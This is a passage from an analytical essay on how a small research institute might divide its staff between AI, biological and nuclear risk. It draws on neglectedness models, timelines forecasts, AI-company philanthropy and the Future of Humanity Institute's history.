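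Increasing returns probably matter more for a narrow topic than for AI, biological or nuclear risk as a whole, since hundreds of people already work on each of those. If α is −0.5 for research on limiting a nuclear war until the topic has 50 people, the next researcher would do 2.2 times as much good when 50 people work on it as when ten do. Under the three-factor formula with constant tractability, the next researcher would do only a fifth as much. An institute that sent all ten of its researchers to the topic when it had ten people would make later arrivals more useful, and it should count that as part of the benefit.

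### MacArthur's exit from nuclear security

Returns may rise again when a field shrinks. The MacArthur Foundation announced in late 2020 that it would leave nuclear security, which by one estimate cut the field's philanthropic funding from $50 million a year to $30 million. If returns are logarithmic and rise back along the same curve as funding falls, the next dollar became 67% more valuable. With an α of 0.5 the increase would be 29%, and with 1.5 it would be 115%. On Toma's figures, MacArthur had supplied about $15 million of the field's $47 million, so losing that money would make the next dollar 47% more valuable under logarithmic returns.

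The curve is reversible only if the tasks MacArthur paid for become available again when it stops paying. That is plausible for continuing work, such as private meetings between Russian and American officials, which another donor can restart if a foundation stops funding them. It is less plausible for research, because a finished study remains finished. When funders leave a research field, researchers use up its easy questions more slowly, but the funders' departure does not create new ones.

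The field may also lose the people who know how to do the work. Toma, who led an association of peace and security funders, predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" with very high confidence. Several organizations had few major funders apart from MacArthur, so they could not easily replace its grants. This informed forecast dates from June 2022, when MacArthur was still making its last grants, so it does not show how many experts eventually left. Toma also had a professional interest in attracting new donors.

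Some observers drew the opposite lesson and thought MacArthur had left because its money had achieved little. If they were right, the next dollar might be two thirds more valuable than before and still be a poor investment. The departure could even help if the remaining funders dropped old approaches and tried better ones.

The foundation's explanation gives this view some support. From 2015 its nuclear programme was a time-limited "big bet" on ending the production and stockpiling of material for nuclear weapons, and it spent about $20 million a year. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that evaluators in 2021 found no clear path from this work to the programme's intermediate and long-term goals within the time allowed. Valerie Chang, who ran the programme, said the foundation was leaving the field because it lacked a "line of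 sight" to the programme's main goal.

The evaluators examined only MacArthur's strategy on weapons material, not the nuclear field as a whole or all of its grantees' work, and they warned readers against using the report to judge either. The strategy also suffered from bad timing, since the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018. Chang told Inside Philanthropy that grantees had produced credible policy proposals and helped keep communication between governments open. MacArthur put $9.2 million of the first $21.3 million of its final grants into continuing nuclear dialogues, more than into any other purpose, so it evidently still valued that work.

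MacArthur's exit can't settle the value of α, because nobody measured what an extra dollar achieved before and after it. An institute considering nuclear work could learn more by finding out which useful projects closed and whether their former staff would return. If the staff are still available, the increase of two thirds is a reasonable guess for those projects. If they have retired or changed fields, a new donor would have to pay to train replacements first.

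### Money and skilled people

The value of a dollar depends on the people available to spend it well, and the value of a researcher depends on the money available to support them. Economists call two inputs complements when more of one makes the other more useful. A simple way to combine funding F and talent T is

$$E = \sqrt{F \times T}$$

where E is effective effort. Doubling both inputs doubles effective effort, but doubling only the money raises it by 41%.

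Suppose nuclear security loses 40% of its money and then 40% of its skilled people. If donors later restore all the money but the people don't come back, effective effort under the formula recovers to only 77% of its former level.

Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, use a more flexible model of the same kind, in which the weight on funding differs between researchers. They assume that doubling both a researcher's funding and time doubles their output, so the study does not test whether returns fall. It does show how differently scientists value funding and time. In a survey of professors at about 150 American institutions, the median respondent would give up only 10 cents of salary for another dollar of research funding, but $68 for one less hour of administrative work.

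When money grows faster than the number of skilled people, each additional person contributes more to effective effort. Whether that person also does more good depends on how fast the returns to effective effort fall. If the benefit of another unit of E falls as E to the power α, the value of the next researcher is proportional to

$$F^{(1-\alpha)/2} \times T^{-(1+\alpha)/2}$$

More funding helps the next researcher but also uses up opportunities. If α is below 1, the help outweighs the lost opportunities, so the next researcher becomes more valuable. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel. Above 1, the next researcher becomes less valuable.

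Coefficient Giving's budget for AI grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. Suppose that total funding for AI safety also grew sixfold while the number of skilled people doubled. The table gives the value of an extra researcher and of an extra dollar as multiples of their earlier values.

| α | Next researcher | Next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
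| 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The next researcher becomes more valuable in absolute terms only if α is below about 0.44, but in every row the researcher's value triples relative to the dollar's. A donor and an institute could therefore agree on the facts and reasonably choose different risks. The donor might move to nuclear security because money is scarce there, while the institute keeps its people in AI because that field has grants nobody is available to use.

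The formula ignores differences in productivity between skilled people. Bertolotti and colleagues estimated how productive each professor expected to be with a given amount of money and time. Within narrow fields, a professor at the 90th percentile expected to be about 29 times as productive as one at the 10th. The economists inferred these beliefs from answers to hypothetical questions, and they regard the result as a plausible upper bound. Even so, it is larger than the factor of 20 by which logarithmic returns would favour the less crowded field in the earlier example. If a researcher's skills suit one risk much better than another, that difference could easily outweigh crowding.

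### Research by AI systems

AI systems now do some alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend), and they can either substitute for human researchers or complement them. If they substitute, they make the field more crowded. Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment and AI agents do as much of the same work as another 9,000 people would. Under logarithmic returns, the value of adding one more person falls to a tenth of what it was, and with an α of 0.5 it falls to about a third.

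AI agents are most likely to replace people on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as adjusting a training method until a model gives fewer deceptive answers on a test. The agents can run many versions of the experiment and keep the one with the best score. A recent graduate who would mainly run those experiments may add little.

Someone still has to decide whether the test measures the right thing, and whether a method that works on today's models would work on a system that can recognize the test. If people remain better at these judgements, more automated experiments give them more to judge. Suppose the square-root formula applies to experiments and human judgement, and the number of experiments rises a hundredfold. With an α of 0.5, another person with good judgement becomes about three times as valuable. Under logarithmic returns, that person's value stays the same, which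 is still much better than a fall to a tenth.

Automation also lets a laboratory spend a grant on computing power without first hiring someone, which could worsen the shortage of experienced supervisors in AI safety. Automation is less useful for work that requires personal trust or physical access. An AI agent can analyse how a nuclear crisis might escalate, but it can't take a retired general's place in a private meeting with Chinese officials or install the air filters that would slow a pandemic.

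## Effort still to come, and when each risk may arrive

Counting the people working on a risk this year leaves out past work and the work that others will do before the danger arrives. In Cotton-Barratt's model, all of this work counts towards a solution.

How crowded a field is depends on when the risk may arrive. Suppose 100 people work on each of two risks, nobody has worked on either before, and neither field grows. A risk due in five years will receive 500 researcher-years of work before it arrives, and one due in 50 years will receive 5,000. If the two risks are equally likely and returns to research are logarithmic, the next researcher does ten times as much good on the earlier risk.

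### AI that arrives soon and AI that arrives later

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt used this reasoning to compare AI safety work that prepares for roughly human-level AI within 20 years with work that prepares for its arrival in 20 to 70 years. Almost everyone at the time thought the later period much more likely. But only people working then could prepare for early AI, whereas a larger and richer field would have decades to prepare for late AI.

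His first model measures the direct value of a little extra work and assumes that it doesn't affect how much work others do. With S for the early problem and L for the late one, and the other letters as in his formula for comparing two risks,

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)} = 0.22 \times 1.5 \times 10 = 3.3$$

Early AI was about a fifth as likely as late AI, but present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it because researchers could see more clearly what it would require. Late AI would also receive ten times as much work in total. Together, these factors made an extra unit of work on early AI worth about 3.3 times as much as one on late AI.

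The second model makes the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work. Total effort on each problem grows exponentially, so anything that raises the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher from then on. If a field has done 1,000 researcher-years of work and an institute adds 10, then by the time the total would have reached 50,000, the institute's 10 will have become 500. Under logarithmic returns a 1% increase is worth the same at any size, so the date of the danger drops out. What matters is h, the work people have done so far:

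$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{h(L)}{h(S)} = 0.22 \times 3 = 0.66$$

On this model, work on late AI was about one and a half times as valuable.

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates. They had discussed the probabilities together beforehand, but not the other quantities.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
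| Relevance of present work, early to late | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total effort by the deadline, late to early | 5 | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Effort so far, late to early | 5 | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Combining the lowest figures in the first model gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. Perhaps no researcher held either set of extreme views, but Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion.

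He built the models to err in different directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He was most confident that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good project on one is often better than a typical project on the other. He also leaned towards more work on early AI, partly because the fear of looking foolish discourages it. Someone who spends 20 years preparing for an event with a 1% chance of happening will usually seem, in hindsight, to have wasted that time.

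### The timing of labour

The best time to do a piece of work depends on the kind of work it is. In an essay that Cotton-Barratt drew on, Ord argued that research on a specific danger is usually worth more when the danger is close. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may find that the risk lay elsewhere, or that other people would have done the work anyway. Ord called this problem nearsightedness and thought it could make specific research worth less than a tenth as much if done early rather than later.

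Other kinds of work gain from an early start. A movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if someone corrects it soon. Training is more useful at the start of a career than near the end, and an hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so extra people can't always make up for lost time. Ord was least certain about this last effect.

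He concluded that people should spend more of the next decade on growth, training and strategy, and more of the following decades on researching specific risks. Money, political influence and committed supporters are also safer investments than a particular research project, because people can redirect them once the danger is clearer. He allowed for some early research, mainly to show that a risk was credible and to attract academics.

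Ord later added Cotton-Barratt's argument as a major reason to do more specific research early. If the danger comes sooner than expected, fewer people will have worked on it, so each person's contribution will matter more.

His advice depended on the forecasts of the time. The median expert in the survey he used gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, then about 25 years away. The decade he set aside mainly for growth has now passed, so by his schedule research on specific risks should already be getting a larger share of the effort.

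### Forecasts in 2026

People now expect advanced AI much sooner than they used to. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, which he defines loosely as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI early, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but even his 80% interval extends past 2050.

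A smooth curve through Ord's figures gives a probability of roughly 60% for the next 20 years and 25% for the following 50, a ratio of about 2.4, compared with 0.22 in 2015. With the other medians unchanged, early AI would lead by a factor of 36 in the direct-value model and 7 in the growth model.

The other medians have probably changed too. AI safety researchers now do much more work that assumes AI will come soon, and Ord suspects that some are betting on an early date rather than just hedging against it. If past work on early AI is now three times that on late AI, the growth model gives 2.4 divided by 3, or 0.8, and late AI ranks above early AI again. Ord thinks governments and universities still do too little to prepare for an early date.

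A 20-year dividing line is also less useful now, because many current plans would produce results well before then. Cotton-Barratt said that anyone could move the line without changing the structure of the comparison. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so moving the line to five years makes the probability ratio 0.25, close to the 2015 figure. The ratio is above 1 for someone who shares Kokotajlo's median.

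According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in July, Ord agrees that work for short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but wants a balanced portfolio. The difference in neglectedness depends on how much work people will do after the first five years, and much of that work depends on money that has not yet arrived.

### Money from AI companies' shares

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, puts the company's and its employees' charitable commitments at about $144 billion at the share price of 23 November. That figure excludes a separate pledge by the seven founders to give away 80% of their shares.

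In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) made a rough estimate in May that includes OpenAI. Ransohoff added the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's stake of about 26% in the company to the expected giving by Anthropic's founders and employees, for a total of about $370 billion. Ransohoff assumed that donors would want to spend 10% of this a year. That is $37 billion a year, or perhaps $100 billion if the companies' values double and donors give faster.

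| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion | Shares already contributed, no timetable for giving |
| Anthropic employees | About $23 billion | Estimate of pledged shares |
| Anthropic's match for its employees | About $53 billion | Estimate, at $95 a share |
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion at the offer price | Pledge, not legally binding |
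| OpenAI Foundation | About $220 billion | Value of its stake in May |
| Anthropic's labour market programme | $200 million | Committed |
| OpenAI Foundation's health data grants | Over $125 million | Grants |
| OpenAI Foundation's 2026 community fund | $50 million | Grants to 163 nonprofits |

The large sums are for charitable causes of all kinds, and their value changes with the share price. A month before the offering, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the founders' pledge at about 30% less than it was worth at the offer price. The founders can also withdraw the pledge.

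Few of the commitments so far aim to reduce existential risk. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes grants for scientific datasets that should help researchers develop medicines. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists local services, arts organizations and journalism. Anthropic has promised $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career people at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco.

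The Public Benefit Fund may not add much to independent safety research either. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company does its AI safety research in-house because that work also has commercial value. It created the fund to pursue its mission in new ways, such as large donations to traditional nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people, with workers whose jobs AI disrupts as the main example.

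Nobody knows what share will go to AI safety. If 5% of Ransohoff's lower figure did, that would add $1.85 billion a year, nearly tripling the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. A 1% share would increase AI safety funding by only about a third.

The money will also take time to arrive. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027. Employees can put shares into donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on to charities. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, quotes a historian of philanthropy who says that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes.

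AI safety organizations have relied on a donor's expected wealth before. When FTX collapsed, people who had left their jobs to start new organizations had to compete for much less money than they expected.

### Who could spend it

Someone also has to find projects worth funding. A Coefficient Giving staff member guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world do serious work evaluating AI safety grants. In late 2025 the funder's technical safety team had three grant investigators, who handled more than $140 million that year, or about $47 million each. At that rate, 30 to 60 people could handle $1.4 billion to $2.8 billion a year, so tripling Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion would take up all of their time.

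The team's growth suggests that grantmakers have been in short supply. It tripled its staff within about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million to over $140 million. The team says the impact of each dollar stayed about the same, whereas the later grants should have achieved less if good projects had been running out. But the grantmakers were judging their own work, and nobody can yet measure how much those grants reduced the risk.

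Funders could also use methods that need fewer evaluators. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million for a private spacecraft, and 26 teams spent more than $100 million trying to win it. Governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to subsidize pneumococcal vaccines that met a set standard, without choosing the manufacturer in advance. Both methods require a target that judges can recognize. A funder could offer a prize for a tool that detects a particular kind of deception in an AI model, but the rules for a prize on making superintelligence safe would be much harder to write.

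Funding adds to the total effort only when it is spent. If a shortage of grantmakers delays half of the new funding until after transformative AI arrives, an institute that counts every pledged dollar will overestimate how crowded AI safety is.

Some critics worry more about what the donors will fund. People whose wealth comes from an AI company may prefer technical research, which can make its products safer and easier to sell, to campaigns for a pause or strict regulation. The critics fear that researchers will move to the work that gets funded and that groups opposed to the companies will lose influence. The Public Benefit Fund's rules partly fit this concern, because it can't use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. But Anthropic has separately given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which advocates AI safeguards.

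New donors could also make funding more varied. One source has supplied more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety, and as a private foundation it can't pay for political campaigns. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as its main donor's marginal AI grants, because they include work that donor is badly placed to fund. Technical research could therefore become crowded while political advocacy remains short of money, so an institute should forecast funding separately for each kind of AI work.

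### Whether biological and nuclear risk will grow too

Work on biological risk will probably receive some of the new money, because AI companies have their own reasons to support it. Their models could help someone make a pathogen, and the companies want to show that the same models help defenders. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, from May 2026, OpenAI offers a biology model to vetted developers and US government partners who work on pandemic preparedness. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity budget has also grown about as fast as its AI budget. The OpenAI Foundation's spending on the life sciences is less relevant, because most of it is meant to cure ordinary diseases.

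Nuclear security has no similar group of newly rich donors with a personal connection to the subject. Its philanthropic funding has fallen since the MacArthur Foundation left, so it is reasonable to forecast flat funding, but a small share of the money from AI's new donors could make that forecast wrong. If they gave 0.1% of Ransohoff's $37 billion to nuclear security, the field would gain $37 million a year, nearly doubling its funding. A war scare could also attract donors, and governments would spend heavily once a crisis had begun, though that would be too late for some projects.

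The risks also differ in timing. Transformative AI may arrive once, after a period of preparation, whereas a nuclear war could start in any year, and only work done by then can help. Someone who improves crisis communications today reduces the danger both next year and in 2040, so long as the system still works. Nuclear weapons already exist, so researchers are less likely to prepare for the wrong version of the threat.

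### If effort on AI triples

If total effort on AI by the deadline is three times what an institute had assumed, and effort on nuclear risk is unchanged, an extra AI researcher does a third as much good as the institute expected, assuming logarithmic returns. The break-even ratio of AI effort to nuclear effort stays the same, but the actual ratio triples. If work on the two risks had seemed equally valuable, an extra nuclear researcher now does three times as much good as an extra AI researcher.

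Tripling the number of people in a field doesn't immediately triple its total effort. In an invented example, AI risk has 1,000 researchers and 3,000 researcher-years of useful past work, while nuclear risk has 200 researchers and 600 researcher-years. AI risk is five times as large, so an additional researcher would do equal good in either field. The AI field then grows steadily to 3,000 people over ten years and stays at that size, while the nuclear field doesn't grow.

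| Years until the danger | Total AI effort | Total nuclear effort | Ratio of effort | Value of nuclear work relative to AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,400 | 1,000 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 1,600 | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 23,000 | 2,600 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 53,000 | 4,600 | 11.5 | 2.3 |

The expected growth hardly matters if the deadline is two years away. With a 20-year deadline, nuclear work is still only 2.3 times as valuable as AI work, because the total effort includes the years before the AI field reached its full size. If the deadline is equally likely to be 5 or 20 years away, nuclear work is about 1.5 times as valuable, which is closer to the 5-year result because an extra researcher-year makes more difference when the total is small.

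The table gives both risks the same deadline, but a difference in timing can matter more than a tripling of staff. If AI risk arrives in five years and nuclear risk in 20, the ratio of effort is only 2.3, and the next researcher does about twice as much good on AI as on nuclear risk, even though the AI field is growing. If the dates are reversed, the ratio is 33, and nuclear work is nearly seven times as valuable.

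How much the growth reduces the value of joining now also depends on its cause. Anthropic's employees will be able to sell their shares whatever the institute does, so the direct-value model fits the money they give. If the AI field grows because existing researchers train new ones, the growth model fits better. An early contribution then grows along with the field, and the forecast tripling reduces the value of joining now much less.

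### Building a field

If early work can attract later work, an institute might do more good by recruiting and training people than by doing research. Cotton-Barratt's models suggested that work on late AI is useful mainly because it attracts later work. Ord gives two examples of what early organizers can achieve. In 2009 he helped found Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago he had to ask what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", and the field now has hundreds of practitioners.

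Slow projects can still be worth choosing even if the danger may come early. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect. Since he gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving by then, the book keeps about 80% of its value. AI safety is also more neglected now than it will be later, which is another reason to prefer direct work, and sometimes a stronger one than the chance of early arrival. Taking both into account, he guesses that someone whose best option needs five to ten years to have an effect should still choose it about half the time.

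Suppose a researcher can spend a year either on research or on training one person who would otherwise have worked on something unrelated. The trainee starts research two years from now and continues until the danger arrives. The year of training then yields ten researcher-years if the danger arrives in 12 years, but none if it arrives in two.

That tenfold return is worth less in a field that is about to grow. Suppose both dates are equally likely and the field will have done ten times as much work by the later one. Each researcher-year is then worth a tenth as much at the later date, so the trainee's ten researcher-years are worth as much as one at the earlier date. The year of research is useful at either date, which makes it worth about 10% more than the training. In the nuclear field from the table, total effort only triples between the two dates, and training is worth 2.5 times as much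 as research.

By this reasoning, general recruitment is more valuable in nuclear security than in AI safety, which already has thousands of people passing through fellowships. But trainees are useful only if someone will pay them, and nuclear organizations are short of money. An institute building the nuclear field would probably have to find donors as well as students. In AI safety, it would do better to train supervisors and grantmakers, who are scarce, since one more grant investigator might put tens of millions of dollars a year to use.

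Some early donors argue for giving before the new wealth arrives. If a charity will receive $1.1 million this year and $10 million next year, an extra $100,000 adds 9% if given this year but 1% if given next year. Spending it this year could also prepare the charity to use the larger sum well. Large funders could weaken this argument by spending sooner, as Coefficient Giving has begun to do.

Ord warned that rapid growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Recruiters also need something to show people, and he thought a movement would struggle to survive if its ideas stayed abstract for too long. An institute that stopped all research might find it hard to persuade anyone that the field was worth joining.

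## Dividing the effort of a ten-person institute

The comparisons so far mostly concern adding one researcher to a field. An institute has ten to assign, and each person it adds to a field leaves slightly less useful work there for the next. Its directors therefore need a rule for dividing the group as well as a ranking of the risks.

### The allocation rule

Assume that returns are logarithmic. For each risk, let w be its importance, r the number of researchers at other organizations and a the number the institute assigns to it. Importance combines the size of the risk with its tractability. (It is unrelated to the relevance weights used earlier to count existing effort, which share the letter w.) The institute should choose the values of a that maximize

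$$\sum_i w_i \ln(r_i + a_i), \qquad \text{where } \sum_i a_i = 10 \text{ and } a_i \ge 0$$

One more researcher on a risk raises this total by about w/(r + a). If that figure is higher for biological risk than for AI, the directors can do more good by moving someone from AI to biological risk. They should keep moving people until the figure is the same for every risk the institute works on. A risk it doesn't work on may have a lower figure, since there is nobody left to move away, but it can't have a higher one. If λ is the shared figure, the best division satisfies

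$$\frac{w_i}{r_i + a_i} = \lambda \ \text{ if } a_i > 0, \qquad \frac{w_i}{r_i} \le \lambda \ \text{ if } a_i = 0$$

To find this division, the directors start with the risk that has the highest w/r and add people until its w/r falls to that of the second risk. They then add people to both, keeping the two ratios equal, until the ratios fall to that of the third risk or the staff run out.

### Ten researchers and three risks

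The numbers in this example are invented, and the units of importance are arbitrary.

| Risk | Importance (w) | Other researchers (r) | Value of the institute's first researcher | Value of one more after ten have joined | Total gain if all ten join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.100 |
| Biological | 3 | 200 | 0.0150 | 0.0143 | 0.146 |
| Nuclear | 0.5 | 50 | 0.0100 | 0.0083 | 0.091 |

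All ten researchers should work on biological risk. They would increase its workforce only from 200 to 210, so the value of adding another researcher there would fall by about 5% and stay well above the value of adding one to AI or nuclear risk. Another researcher would be equally valuable in all three fields only after 100 people had joined biological risk.

The result changes if the institute finds a very small field. Suppose five people work on a specialism with an importance of 0.1. The first newcomer is worth 0.1/5, or 0.02, more than on any of the three main risks. But two newcomers raise the workforce by 40%, and their successors would do more good on biological risk. If x people join the specialism and the rest work on biological risk, the two are level when

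$$\frac{0.1}{5 + x} = \frac{3}{210 - x}, \qquad \text{so } x \approx 1.9$$

About two people should go to the specialism and eight to biological risk. This does only 3% more good than sending all ten to biological risk. Sending all ten to the specialism, because it ranks first for the next researcher, would do 25% less. 80,000 Hours warns in *A framework for comparing global problems* that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, so the directors should also check that the specialism's high score isn't just a result of how they defined it.

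### Doubling and halving the inputs

Real estimates of importance and headcount can easily be wrong by a factor of two. The table changes one input at a time, starting from the version with the specialism, and rounds to whole people.

| Change | Best division of the ten |
|---|---|
| None | 8 biological, 2 specialism |
| AI twice as important, or with half the researchers | 10 AI |
| AI half as important, or with twice the researchers | No change |
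| Biological risk twice as important, or with half the researchers | 10 biological |
| Biological risk half as important, or with twice the researchers | 5 AI, 5 specialism |
| Nuclear risk twice as important | 9 nuclear, 1 specialism |
| Nuclear risk with half the researchers | 8 nuclear, 2 specialism |
| Nuclear risk half as important, or with twice the researchers | No change |
| Specialism twice as important | 8 specialism, 2 biological |
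| Specialism with half the researchers | 6 biological, 4 specialism |
| Specialism half as important, or with twice the researchers | 10 biological |

Twelve of the 16 changes alter the division, and seven of them move most of the staff out of biological risk. Raising AI's importance by slightly more than half would be enough to cause that move.

Mistakes matter less than these swings suggest. If AI were twice as important as the directors thought, an institute that had put everyone on biological risk would still do about three quarters of the good it could have done. The division swings easily because the options are close in value, which is also why a wrong choice loses only part of the benefit.

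### Specialising or spreading

Dividing the staff equally among the three main risks would do 79% as much good as putting all ten on biological risk, and it would give very little protection against having misjudged the risks. If AI is twice as important as the institute thought, two thirds of the staff are still in the wrong fields, so the equal division does 75% as much good as the best choice, compared with 74% for specialising in biological risk.

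Uncertainty about a risk's importance is not itself a reason for the institute to spread its effort. As with disputed probabilities, it can use the average, so if AI's importance is equally likely to be 2 or 18, the institute can treat it as 10. Investors spread their money because losing half of it hurts them more than gaining the same amount helps. An institute of ten has less reason to be cautious, because other people already work on all three risks and its choice barely changes the overall mix. The better arguments for spreading effort rely on factors the formula leaves out.

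The largest omission is personal fit. The reference entry *Personal fit* defines it as a person's productivity in a job divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. 80,000 Hours has said that fit can make a difference of up to 100 times between causes, and its *Advanced series* says that choosing a different issue might raise someone's impact by over 100 times. Both are upper figures. The 80,000 Hours article *Personal fit* gives a more modest example, in which the top 30% of people in a job produce twice as much as the average. Someone who expects to be in that group in one job and average in another could reasonably choose the first, even if the second is up to twice as valuable on average. The article adds that people often overstate how well anyone can predict these differences.

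Even a modest difference in fit can change the best allocation in this example. A researcher who is equally productive in both fields does 1.5 times as much good on biological risk as on AI, so anyone who would be less than two thirds as productive in biology would do more good on AI. Suppose six of the ten are machine learning researchers who would be half as productive in biology, and the other four are biologists. Leaving each group in its own field does about 16% more good than putting everyone on biological risk.

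The time needed to retrain also affects whether a researcher should switch fields. If an AI researcher needs two years to become useful in biosecurity and the danger is ten years away, retraining takes a fifth of the available time and switching is still worthwhile. If the danger is five years away, retraining takes two fifths of the time, and the researcher should stay in AI.

A team may also be too small to work properly. If a project on the specialism needs at least three people from the institute, sending three is still slightly better than sending none. If it needs five, all ten should work on biological risk. An institute could avoid this minimum by lending two people to a group already working on the specialism.

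### Learning which risk matters

The institute could spend some of its time investigating the risks before committing to one. Suppose again that AI's importance is equally likely to be 2 or 18. Without more information, everyone should work on biological risk. If the directors could learn the true value first, they would switch to AI half the time and do 11% more good on average.

One researcher-year is 1% of what ten people can do in ten years, so an investigation sure to settle the question would be an excellent use of a year. With a one in ten chance of success, it would only just be worth the time. People who spent 50 to 100 hours debating AI risk barely converged, so another study of its probability might well not be worth a year. A review of what government biosecurity programmes fund seems more likely to be worthwhile, and other institutes could use the results.

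### When several institutes find the same gap

The formula treats r as fixed, but other institutes may be making the same calculation. If 30 ten-person institutes use the figures in the three-risk example and all choose biological risk, its workforce rises from 200 to 500. Another researcher on biological risk is then worth 0.006, compared with 0.010 on AI. Together, the institutes should have assigned about 148 people to AI, 144 to biological risk and 7 to nuclear risk.

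Tiny fields become crowded much faster than large ones. If five institutes each send two people to the specialism, its workforce triples, and one more person there would then do only about half as much good as one more person working on biological risk.

Institutes can avoid this by publishing their plans early or asking funders who else has applied. If they can't find out what the others plan to do, each of the 30 could toss a coin between AI and biological risk, which would bring the group close to the right division.

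Institutes that can coordinate should also compare their relative strengths. Suppose one institute could produce 2 units of good on AI risk or 1.8 on biological risk, and another could produce 1 on AI risk or 0.5 on biological risk. Both would do more good on AI, but if each risk needs one of them, the first should take biological risk and the second AI. Together they would then produce 2.8 units, compared with 2.5 the other way round.

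### How the Future of Humanity Institute chose its subjects

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and in its early years it had only three salaried researchers besides its director. Its principles were close to the allocation rule. Sandberg (2024), one of its researchers, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that it tried to work where its "marginal benefit was greatest" and to leave many worthy topics to others. From 2016 its website listed three conditions for a question: it had to be critically important for humanity's future, it had to be unduly neglected, and the researchers needed some idea of how to make progress on it. These closely match scale, neglectedness and tractability.

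FHI aimed to start new subjects, show that progress was possible and hand them on once they were established, but its changes of subject had more varied causes. Around 2010 it moved away from the ethics of human enhancement, although academic and public interest was still strong, because the likely impact looked small compared with that of work on catastrophic risks and AI. Importance seems to have mattered more than crowding in that decision. AI became a major subject after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). The AI governance team became FHI's largest, then left the university in 2021 to escape administrative restrictions, although the move also fitted the plan of handing subjects on.

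Funding also limited which subjects FHI could study. Its first major project was a European Union-funded study of human enhancement, and its researchers sometimes worked on less relevant topics to bring in money. The reinsurance company Amlin later provided about a fifth of FHI's funding up to 2016, for research on insurance industry risks that Sandberg says was not a natural fit. He concludes that long-term funding with fewer restrictions on topic is more valuable than a large sum. An institute whose grants are tied to one risk can apply the allocation rule only to the staff it is free to move.

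At its peak FHI had around 40 staff and let them form their own subgroups. It could change direction without retraining people because it hired on two- or three-year contracts and offered extensions to perhaps 30% of hires. Its breadth helped in early 2020, when its biosafety team warned colleagues about the new coronavirus and then studied which government measures worked against it. A group that had moved everyone to AI would have had nobody ready to do this.

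Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from hiring and raising funds in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. According to its closing statement, AI laboratories, government agencies and nonprofits now pursue topics that were once marginal. The statement and Sandberg's history are both insiders' accounts, and nobody can know what FHI would have achieved with other subjects. If these accounts are right about FHI's influence, a new institute copying its list of topics would enter much more crowded fields than FHI did.

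The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which started in 2012, chose the same core subject as FHI. Sandberg thinks the two institutes benefited from each other's different approaches to similar questions. Groups that try different methods duplicate less of each other's work than the formula implies, so a simple headcount overstates how much each institute crowded the other's subject.

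### A direct comparison of resilient foods and AGI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compared the value of spending more on AGI safety and on resilient foods. These are foods that people could produce with little sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Smoke from a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could block the sun for five to ten years, and the world stores only about half a year's food.

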